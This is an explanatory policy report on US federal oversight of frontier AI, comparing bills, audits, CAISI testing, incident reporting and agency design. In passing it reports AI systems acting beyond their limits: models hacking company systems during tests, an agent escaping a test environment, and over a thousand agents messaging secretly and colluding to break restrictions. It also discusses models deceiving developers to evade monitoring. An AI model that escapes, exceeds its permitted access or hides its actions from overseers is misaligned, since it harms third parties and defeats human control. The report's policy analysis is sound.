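# Federal oversight of advanced AI and the design of audits for high-risk systems

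## What would it mean to oversee and audit advanced AI?

Federal oversight of advanced AI means supervision by US government agencies of the companies that build the most capable AI models. One tool for this is an audit, in which an outside party with access to a company's non-public information checks the company's safety claims and practices against a stated standard. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law that puts a federal body in charge of the risks of these models or requires their developers to undergo an audit. An office in the Commerce Department tests models when companies agree. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that adds voluntary tests of models' hacking ability. Several bills would create legal duties.

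### Frontier models, weights and compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its day. Unlike a program that only reads number plates, it can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software and answering questions about chemistry. The cutoff for the frontier is a matter of choice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, sets it by performance and includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the amount of computing that went into the model, which is easier to count.

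A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Anyone who copies the weights and has the hardware can run the model without the developer's permission and try to strip out its safeguards. Unauthorized access to weights is the first of the "critical safety incidents" that developers would have to report under the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

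Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this adjusting takes. Under the July text, a model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, a 1 with 26 zeros after it. A supercomputer performing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to do that many. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that shape the model's behavior), so a company that continues training an existing model adds to that model's total. Compute is only a stand-in for capability, but it appeals to legislators because a developer can know the figure before anyone has tested the model.

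Internal use is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without releasing it. The July text defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, not counting outside testers. The bill would require large developers to publish how they decide whether to deploy a model and, separately, how they decide whether to use it internally. The reason, according to Brundage and colleagues, is that a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer. In the last days of July 2026, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had already reported that one of its agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. No customer had given the models these tasks. A check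 that begins at public release would come too late for an accident in pre-release testing.

### Evaluations, audits, certificates and licenses

If a furniture maker's accounts list $2 million of timber in its warehouse, someone can go in and count the planks, but even after an accurate count they may know little about the rest of the business. The AI counterpart to this count is an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives its users.

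An audit covers more than a test of the model. In a financial audit, an outside accountant reads ledgers and bank statements that the public never sees, questions the staff, and gives an opinion on whether the company's figures are fair and its books follow the accounting rules. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI developers. Their auditors would have "deep, secure access to non-public information", which they would use to verify a company's claims about safety and security and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues insist on examining the whole company because the problem may be who can access the weights or how managers make safety decisions, which auditors can't discover by testing the model alone.

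Certification is the signed statement at the end of an audit, which a bank can rely on without examining the firm's ledgers itself. Government inspection differs from an audit in where its authority comes from. A tax inspector, for example, doesn't need the firm's invitation and isn't paid by the firm.

Licensing means requiring permission in advance. The term can be confusing in AI policy because a government could license either the organizations that assess AI models or the models themselves. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license private assessors, called "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), much as states license accountants. The models would need no license. By contrast, the MONITOR Act, a newer Senate bill from Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI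 bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

An accountant can truthfully confirm that a firm followed the bookkeeping rules even if its business strategy is ruining it. Similarly, in a compliance audit of an AI developer, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own frontier AI framework, meaning its written rules for finding, judging and reducing catastrophic risks. A developer with weak rules can pass by obeying them. In an adequacy assessment, the reviewer judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The July text provides for both, but as Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, points out, only the very largest developers would face an adequacy assessment.

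The comparison with financial auditing has limits. Accountants work from settled standards and examine a financial year that is already over. In AI, Brundage and colleagues report, standards for how companies should work with outside assessors are only beginning to form, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on private information. Developers also keep changing the model or the software around it, so a conclusion that was correct at the time of the audit may become misleading within weeks. Finally, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit under government supervision, oversees the firms that audit listed American companies. AI auditing has no equivalent, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers create one.

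### Two meanings of "high-risk"

People who write about "high-risk AI" may have either of two quite different things in mind.

A system can be high-risk because of the decisions it is used to make, even if the technology is simple. For example, a bank may use a basic statistical model to score loan applicants, or an employer may use software to sift résumés. An error can wrongly deny someone a loan or a job. Each error harms one applicant, but a widely used system may harm a great many.

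The other is a model capable of catastrophe, whatever its customers use it for. The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The bill counts only certain kinds of incident, which *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) summarizes. They include help with building a biological weapon and a model's escape from its developer's control.

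The loan-scoring model is high-risk because of how it is used, but it could hardly cause a catastrophe. An unreleased frontier model in a developer's data center may be able to cause one, even though it is not high-risk in its use. Both meanings might apply when an employer screens applicants with a frontier model, but the checks for each have little in common. An audit for hiring bias would not show whether the model can help someone attack a power grid.

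Legislators have tended to treat the two separately. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, noted that the draft would displace state laws on the development of AI models while apparently leaving states free to regulate how people use them. He also noted that it did not mention discrimination or bias.

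No US statute gives "high-risk AI" a single meaning. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has 22 definitions, but none for "high-risk". Other federal documents use different terms. A 2025 Senate bill covers any "advanced artificial intelligence system", meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. President Trump's June 2026 order concerns "covered frontier models", and the test for these is hacking ability on a classified benchmark. A model could easily meet one of these two definitions but not the other.

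### What the federal government does now

The Commerce Department's testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the department renamed it in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is better known for measurement science than enforcement. CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

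The three companies in that headline joined on May 5, 2026, the same day NIST described the work in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that had not yet been released. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models are capable of. A finished chatbot may refuse to discuss a nerve agent, which hides how much information it could provide. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

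All of this evaluation is voluntary, and a company can decline to have its model tested. NIST describes the results as a way to inform the government and encourage "voluntary product improvements". On June 24, 2026, Hale (2026) reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that Meta had not signed an agreement for voluntary review and that the White House was pressing it to follow OpenAI, Google and others.

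The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second channel. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but postponed it that day, saying that parts of it could get in the way of America's lead over China. Roll Call reported in *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) that the administration had considered mandatory reviews but dropped them.

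The remaining provisions gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models. The benchmark does not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which may happen well before the public gets it. The developer may also work with officials to choose those partners, with the aim of strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure. The text does not mention CAISI, though NIST's director has a consulting role.

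Strictly speaking, developers can refuse any request made under the order. Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Senator Josh Hawley welcomed the order but told Roll Call that he would make such monitoring compulsory, and two advocacy groups called on Congress to do so.

On August 3, a White House official said the tests were final but gave Rozen no details of how the government would measure models or report the results. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework had met its August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or say when companies would start to use it. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

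By December, practice seemed to have moved beyond the order's wording. Hashim and colleagues reported on December 4 that a White House body, the SI Force, had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. They also remarked in passing that requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalize what the administration already does. If so, a scheme that is voluntary on paper is now close to the preclearance that section 3(c) disclaims. That is one newsletter's judgment, and outsiders can hardly test it while the framework stays secret. The auditor deadline is more concrete, but Congress has enacted no audit requirement, so a later president could quickly drop it.

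### The main federal proposals

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The bills below are a selection, and none has become law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's record (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026) showed no further action as of September. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

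- October 2023: President Biden issues an order on safe and trustworthy AI, in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023); President Trump revokes it in January 2025.
- September 2025: Senators Hawley and Blumenthal propose mandatory reviews of advanced AI by the Energy Department.
- March 2026: The White House, in its National Policy Framework for AI, urges Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules.
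- June 2, 2026: President Trump signs the order on voluntary cybersecurity tests.
- June 4, 2026: Obernolte and Trahan release the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft.
- July 23, 2026: Both, with four colleagues, introduce the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).
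- November 19, 2026: Trahan publishes a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, in a release carried by Targeted News Service.
- Week ending December 4, 2026: Schiff puts forward the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

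## What would a federal oversight body do?

A federal body for advanced AI could write safety rules, keep a register of developers, read their reports, test their models, decide whether to allow the models' release, and tell Congress what it has learned. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would do most of this work, but would not test models or approve their release. The Secretary of Commerce could, however, suspend a dangerous model in an emergency. Trahan's November revision may change some of the details.

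### Rules, a register and reports

The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives gives the under secretary 180 days from enactment to issue minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks. The requirements would have to cover nine topics, including how a developer sets its danger thresholds, secures its model weights and decides whether to release a model. The public could comment on a draft first, and the under secretary would review the requirements at least once a year.

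It isn't clear how demanding the rules would be. They might require every framework to contain a threshold for help with biological weapons but let the company choose it, or they might fix the threshold. Under the bill, a framework must include "information relating to how" the developer handles each topic, which suggests that the company would choose. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office also calls the rulemaking power "narrow". Still, a determined under secretary could read "minimum requirements" as more than a list of topics to cover. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the regulator set the safety standards and bar it from letting them fall below a level already reached.

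Large developers would have a year from enactment to publish their frameworks, which leaves them about six months to work with the rules if the department finishes them on time, though it may not. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, notes that in 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and that four years later a reportable "critical" incident still had no settled definition.

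The FRONTIER Act avoids part of that problem because the bill itself defines a critical safety incident. The definition covers tampering with or theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control". Developers will probably disagree about whether a company has lost control if a coding agent deletes a folder that its instructions put off limits and an engineer stops it a minute later. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, does include a definition, but it covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would include a great many ordinary chatbot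 mistakes.

A developer would have to report an incident to the under secretary within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to alert a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Members of the public could file confidential reports, but the under secretary would have to review only those from developers. Some states already have similar rules. California gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, according to Brookings, while CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* puts New York's deadline at 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act already closely tracked these states' laws and a bill in Illinois.

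Registration is the closest thing in the July text to a license for developers. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement every year and paying a fee. The statement lists the company's names and offices, three contacts and its main owners. A privately held company must name everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more or has held one in the past five years. For a listed company the cutoff is 50 percent. But the statement contains nothing about the models, and the bill gives the under secretary no grounds for rejecting it.

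The fee would pay only for running the register, so Congress would have to fund staff to read incident reports. Failure to register carries a separate fine of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is a small amount for a company that has spent more than $1 billion on AI. Read literally, the bill would also impose its general penalty for breaking the reporting rules, which is $1 million a day for each violation.

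The under secretary would report to Congress and the president on the incidents the office had reviewed, first by January 1, 2028, and then every year. The bill requires the information in these reports to be anonymous and aggregated, so a committee might learn that developers had lost control of models four times in a year but not which developers.

### One developer's year

Larch is a hypothetical, privately held developer that counts as "large" but not "very large". In this example, the FRONTIER Act became law in its July form exactly one year ago, on January 1.

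By today Larch must have published its framework, hired an outside firm for its first compliance audit and filed its disclosure statement. In February it starts training a new model, which it doesn't have to announce to the government. At the end of March it sends the under secretary a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models. It must send one about every three months, unless it and the under secretary agree on another reasonable schedule.

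In April, the new model is good enough for Larch's engineers to use on the company's own code. At 10 a.m. on a Tuesday in May, one of them finds that the model has broken out of a test environment and is running commands on another company's server. Larch has until 10 a.m. on Friday to report a loss of control to the under secretary, explain why the incident qualifies and state whether it involved internal use. If the server keeps a hospital's ventilators running, Larch must also call law enforcement by 10 a.m. on Wednesday. State attorneys general who have opted in can also get the report. Larch may keep using the model unless the Commerce Department issues an emergency order.

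Larch must publish a report by the time it releases the model in August. The report must cover the model's intended uses, its restrictions, the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. Larch can black out trade secrets and security details if it justifies doing so and sends the under secretary the full version. A knowingly false statement in the report is a violation, but a reasonable, good-faith mistake is not. The under secretary may well see the report for the first time on the day of release.

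In October Larch starts letting customers fine-tune the model. If that change requires a new risk assessment, Larch must publish a second report. In November it loosens one of the thresholds in its framework and has 30 days to publish a justification. The auditor finishes in December, and Larch has another 30 days to post a summary and a redacted copy of the findings. Then it renews its disclosure statement and the cycle starts again. A very large developer would do all of this and also undergo review by a licensed assessor, who would send reports to the company and the government at the same time, at least twice a year.

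The government would learn a good deal about Larch, some of it early. The June summary should cover the new model's internal risks two months before customers get access. But the summary would contain Larch's own assessment, and the under secretary would not have to decide at any point in the year whether the model was safe enough to release.

### Bills with more power over release

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, government testers would examine AI models directly. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a program, and every developer of a covered model would have to take part. Developers would hand over their code, training data and weights on request. Red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) would try to defeat the model's safeguards in classified tests, with the skill of sophisticated criminals or spies. A company that refused to take part could not release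 its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The bill requires only that developers participate, though. It sets no passing standard, and no official would approve or reject a model. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks and could then legally release the model, however serious those risks were. The bill also doesn't state that the tests must finish before release.

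*Review* (2025), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, accepts that the Energy Department would have no formal regulatory power but calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" and predicts that it would certainly become active regulation. The bill partly supports this prediction, since it would require the Energy Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including recommendations on licensing and proposals for monitoring AI hardware. The program would also develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025, with no further action by June 2026 according to *S. 2938*, a page on the tracker Legisletter.

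An earlier Senate bill, S. 5616, would have let an official block a model's release. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it in December 2024 as the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). An AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would have designed an evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and the developer would have run it before release. The office would have compared the results with what a person could do without the model. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook adds little, but one that can explain why a weapon failed may add a lot.

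The head of the office could then open a review lasting up to 90 days and prohibit the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks. The developer would get an explanation and could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each could take another 90 days, so a company that lost every time might wait nine months. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years.

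Even under S. 5616, a developer could have released any model the office had not prohibited, and the office would not have had to review every model. The bill set no waiting period before release, although the Secretary of Commerce could have created one by regulation. The office's power was closer to a veto than to a license. The bill expired about two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

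The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026, would instead forbid release without government approval. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release, as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission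 to Train AI Models*, reports that the department would have complete access to developers' computer systems and data centers.

Some systems could never win approval under Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would also cover systems that show "precursor" traits such as the capacity to deceive humans, which many existing models probably have. The FRONTIER Act is much less strict about deception, since a model that deceives its developer may trigger a report within 72 hours rather than a ban.

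Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. By November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections, Wilkins found that it was gaining support, though it was unclear whether more moderate Democrats would back it.

The SAFE AI Act is closer to the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline of it on November 19. According to the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the government would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency. It would also bring in outsiders to check developers' work, impose civil penalties and have an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". States could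 adopt stronger protections. The announcement doesn't include an approval process, though one of Maloy's remarks could describe one. Maloy said that companies ought to show "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used.

| Proposal | Developer's main duty before release | Can the government refuse a release? | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Publish a report on the model, on release day at the latest | Only by emergency order | Up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking reporting rules |
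| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Take part in Energy Department testing and hand over materials on request | No, if the developer cooperates | At least $1 million a day |
| S. 5616 (expired) | Run a government-designed evaluation and submit the results | Yes, after a review | Up to 10 years in prison; up to $1 million a day |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Obtain a charter, submit a plan and win final approval | Yes | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
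| SAFE AI Act outline | Adopt a safety framework and accept outside checks | Emergency power only | Civil penalties |

### Approval before release, or reports and audits?

The case for approval is that a report often comes too late. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites an incident at OpenAI that became public in July 2026. More than 1,000 AI agents got onto the internet on their own, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour clock starts only when the developer has the facts, so the government might not have heard about the incident until more than two weeks after it began. A report that late would have been little use if the agents had been helping someone release a pathogen.

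Supporters also doubt that companies will stop voluntarily. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each said they would halt or pause work if their models advanced faster than their safeguards, but Sanders's office says none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. Casar told reporters that relying on voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reported. A safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind were among the bill's supporters, according to Cappelletti.

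However, the OpenAI agents escaped inside the company, before any release that an official could have refused. S. 5616 would have made no difference, because under that bill a developer "deploys" a model only when it gives access to someone outside. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, by contrast, the duty to cooperate begins when a developer takes steps to start training, so the Energy Department could ask for the weights of an unreleased model. Sanders and Casar would regulate development directly. The FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries are a weaker form of supervision, but they cover internal use.

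The case for requiring approval is much stronger when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, because anyone can copy them within minutes and no order can recall the copies. Under the July text, publishing weights can require a new public report, but the developer may post it the same day it releases the weights. An emergency order the next morning would bind the developer but do little about copies already downloaded. A 90-day veto like the one in S. 5616 could prevent those downloads if the developer had to wait and the office used its veto.

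Even so, an official can only refuse the right models if the tests are good. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in June 2026 that there were no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) or even help with weapons and hacking. With bad tests, the government might delay a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. Supporters of approval can fairly reply that private auditors would have the same bad tests. The disagreement is then about whether the developer should wait until it can satisfy the reviewer, as under an approval system, or the public should live with the risk in the meantime, as under a reporting system.

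The main argument against requiring approval is that waiting delays AI's benefits. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, called a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake" in a statement from ITIF (2026). He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. This is a serious objection to the Sanders–Casar bill, whose pause has no end date and could be prolonged by a president who disliked AI and left the new department short of staff. The objection is weaker against a 90-day review of a few weapons risks.

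How long developers would wait in practice depends heavily on how many qualified people the government can hire. S. 5616 authorized $50 million and let the office recruit up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill contains no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News noted, so its testers might quickly have a backlog. A backlog would matter less under that bill, because the bill doesn't clearly make developers wait for the results.

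Opponents of a pause also worry about China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, Roll Call reported. His bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on such agreements, but the pause would begin even if no other country had signed one.

Requiring approval could also protect the companies that are already ahead. A review costs a startup about as much as it costs Google, and Google has other products to sell while it waits. S. 5616 opens with a statement that new requirements should not "bar new entrants". A company that can pay for 10^26 operations to train a model from scratch is hardly a small business, but the bill also treats anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as its developer, and anyone who wants to deploy one must run the evaluation. A ten-person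 startup that adapts a published model might have had to run the same evaluation as the company that built it. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this by tying its heaviest duties to revenue and AI spending. An approval law could do the same, but a small company could then release a dangerous model without review.

Americans for Responsible Innovation takes a position in between. It would have the regulator set binding standards and keep an emergency power, subject to prompt court review, for threats that emerge faster than the standards can be updated. It also argues that the government should do the checking at first, because a private market for independent assurance does not yet exist. Combining the Hawley–Blumenthal tests with the FRONTIER Act's emergency power could produce a similar result. Officials would have their own evidence about a model, ideally before its release, and most models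 would not have to wait for approval. The weakness of this arrangement is political, because an official who wanted to stop a release would have to declare an emergency against one of the richest companies in the country, while under an approval system the same official could just withhold approval.

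## Which agency would do this, and what would be left to the states?

Most of the federal bills would put oversight of frontier AI in the Commerce Department, which already houses CAISI. They differ on whether CAISI should do the work and how much funding it should get. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the job to the Energy Department, and Sanders and Casar want a new department. The president would control all of these bodies, so people who distrust a particular president have reason to care what powers the states keep.

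### Making CAISI permanent

No law establishes CAISI, so a commerce secretary could probably close it. Representative Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would write it into law. A House committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the center would stay inside NIST and be renamed the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would continue testing models by agreement with developers, including in classified settings. Its director could send findings directly to the National Security Council. The center would have no power to make or enforce rules, and no federal or state government could use information the center received from a developer to regulate the related activity.

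That last restriction makes companies more willing to share information, but it could cause problems for a regulator. Suppose a developer tells the center that its unreleased model gives good advice on making a nerve agent. An official in the same agency responsible for catastrophic risk apparently couldn't act on that disclosure. It's less clear whether the restriction would also cover what the center learned from its own tests of the model.

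The center would be small. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year. That comes to $60 million over three years, while a company must spend at least $1 billion on AI in the same period to count as "large" under the FRONTIER Act. The center could hire at most 15 experts outside the normal civil service rules, at up to the vice president's salary. Roll Call reported that Obernolte himself called the funding "insufficient". He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove the hiring cap, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

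The *Great American AI Act*, the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have funded CAISI more generously. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would have authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from developers and auditors. CAISI could also have paid technical experts more than the ordinary federal pay scale allows. Its job would have been harder, because it would have licensed the private assessors and received developers' incident reports as well as testing models and writing voluntary guidelines.

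The draft is the best of the Commerce proposals on expertise and resources. It would have kept the people who have already tested frontier models and given them up to ten times the funding, though a company might be less open with testers whose findings could be used against it.

### A new office in one line

The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives doesn't mention CAISI. The only basis for the new under secretary's post is one line in the definitions, which gives the official's title and provides for appointment by the Secretary of Commerce. No other provision sets up an office, authorizes money for it or lets it pay experts above the usual rates.

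This is little to start with, given how many deadlines the office would face. Besides the rules on safety frameworks, the under secretary would have 180 days to issue rules on licensing assessors and on which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties. The office would also have to open confidential channels for incident and risk reports by the same date, all while hiring its first staff and finding office space.

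The appointment method is also odd. The Senate confirms the Commerce Department's other under secretaries, but this one could take office without a hearing, so a secretary who wanted a weak regulator could choose one with little public attention.

The sponsors may have accepted these omissions because they expected the FRONTIER Act to be combined later with the bill to make CAISI permanent, which was already moving through the Science Committee. A Trahan release on Capitol Releases describes the FRONTIER Act as the "Commerce-focused portions" of the June draft. If Congress passed both bills as written, though, the Commerce Department's regulator would have no testers of its own, and CAISI, its testing center, couldn't regulate.

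The proposal in Trahan's November summary would partly fix this by creating an Office of AI Security under an assistant secretary whom the Senate must confirm. An assistant secretary ranks below an under secretary, but senators could question the nominee in public and reject someone unqualified. Confirmation can take months, so if the deadlines for the rules start at enactment, an acting official may write the rules instead. Congress would still have to appropriate money for engineers.

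### The Energy Department or a separate agency

The Energy Department has the strongest case for handling classified testing. It runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and Biometric Update points to its experience in national security research and its supercomputers, which are among the most capable in the world. A tester has to know the right answer to a question about nuclear weapons to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, and the right answer is often classified. The department already employs people cleared to see that information.

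An energy agency is less suited to deciding how a software company should govern itself or report an escaped AI agent. Biometric Update expects both civil-liberties advocates and the industry to question why such an agency, rather than a new independent commission, should check AI models before release.

The June draft divided the work sensibly. NIST and the Energy Department would have run a joint testing program, with the national laboratories charging for their time unless the Commerce Secretary waived the cost. Commerce could then write the rules and pay the laboratories for their nuclear expertise, if it had the budget.

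| Home | Money and staff in the bill | Power over developers | Who chooses the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, under H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year; up to 15 special hires | None; tests by agreement | Secretary of Commerce |
| CAISI, under the June draft | $100 million a year for three years, plus fees; higher pay for experts | Licenses assessors, receives reports | Secretary of Commerce |
| New Commerce office, under the July text | Fees to run the register | Writes rules, licenses assessors, receives reports | Secretary of Commerce |
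| Energy Department, under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No new funding | Compulsory testing | The Energy Secretary runs it |

A separate agency could hire specifically for AI oversight and wouldn't have to compete for a department head's attention with unrelated programs such as weather satellites or nuclear waste. But it would take years to build, and the White House's March 2026 framework opposed creating any new federal body to write AI rules.

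The argument for the White House view is decent for AI used in a regulated industry. The aviation regulator, for example, knows more than any AI agency about what can go wrong in a cockpit. The argument is much weaker for a general-purpose model that might help someone build a weapon, because no existing regulator is responsible for such a model. H.R. 9363 fits the White House position easily, since its center would write no binding rules. The FRONTIER Act fits only if a new rulemaking office inside an existing department doesn't count as a new body.

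### The president's power to fire regulators

Until recently, Congress could try to limit political influence over an agency by putting several commissioners in charge and allowing the president to fire them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this limit on firing is unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission, overruling a 1935 precedent.

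The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the reasoning that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it. An agency exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against private parties or sues them in federal court. An AI commission that set minimum rules for safety frameworks and fined companies for breaking them would clearly do some of these things.

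The Court did protect the governors of the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". A commission founded in 2027 would have trouble showing a similar tradition. A body that only studied models and published its findings, with no power to enforce anything, might still be able to have members protected from removal, since the Court didn't fully define executive power.

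The Court also left open whether the president can directly remove lower officials whom a department head appoints, a group that probably includes the July text's under secretary. This hardly matters in practice, because the president could tell the Commerce Secretary to remove the under secretary and fire the secretary for refusing.

The Congressional Research Service lists several other ways Congress could limit a president's influence over a commission. It could require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members before the commission can act, or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to issue a rule, the president's three members couldn't weaken or strengthen the rules alone. But a president who wanted no AI rules could fire the other two members and leave the commission unable to act.

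The July text has a good deal of protection against an overactive regulator. The secretary must give written reasons for a final order suspending a model, and the developer can challenge it in court. The president can't get around the process by restricting a model for the same reason under another law. But the secretary "may" issue an order and never has to. No clause in the bill would help much if an administration decided to leave a dangerous model alone.

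### Giving public power to private assessors

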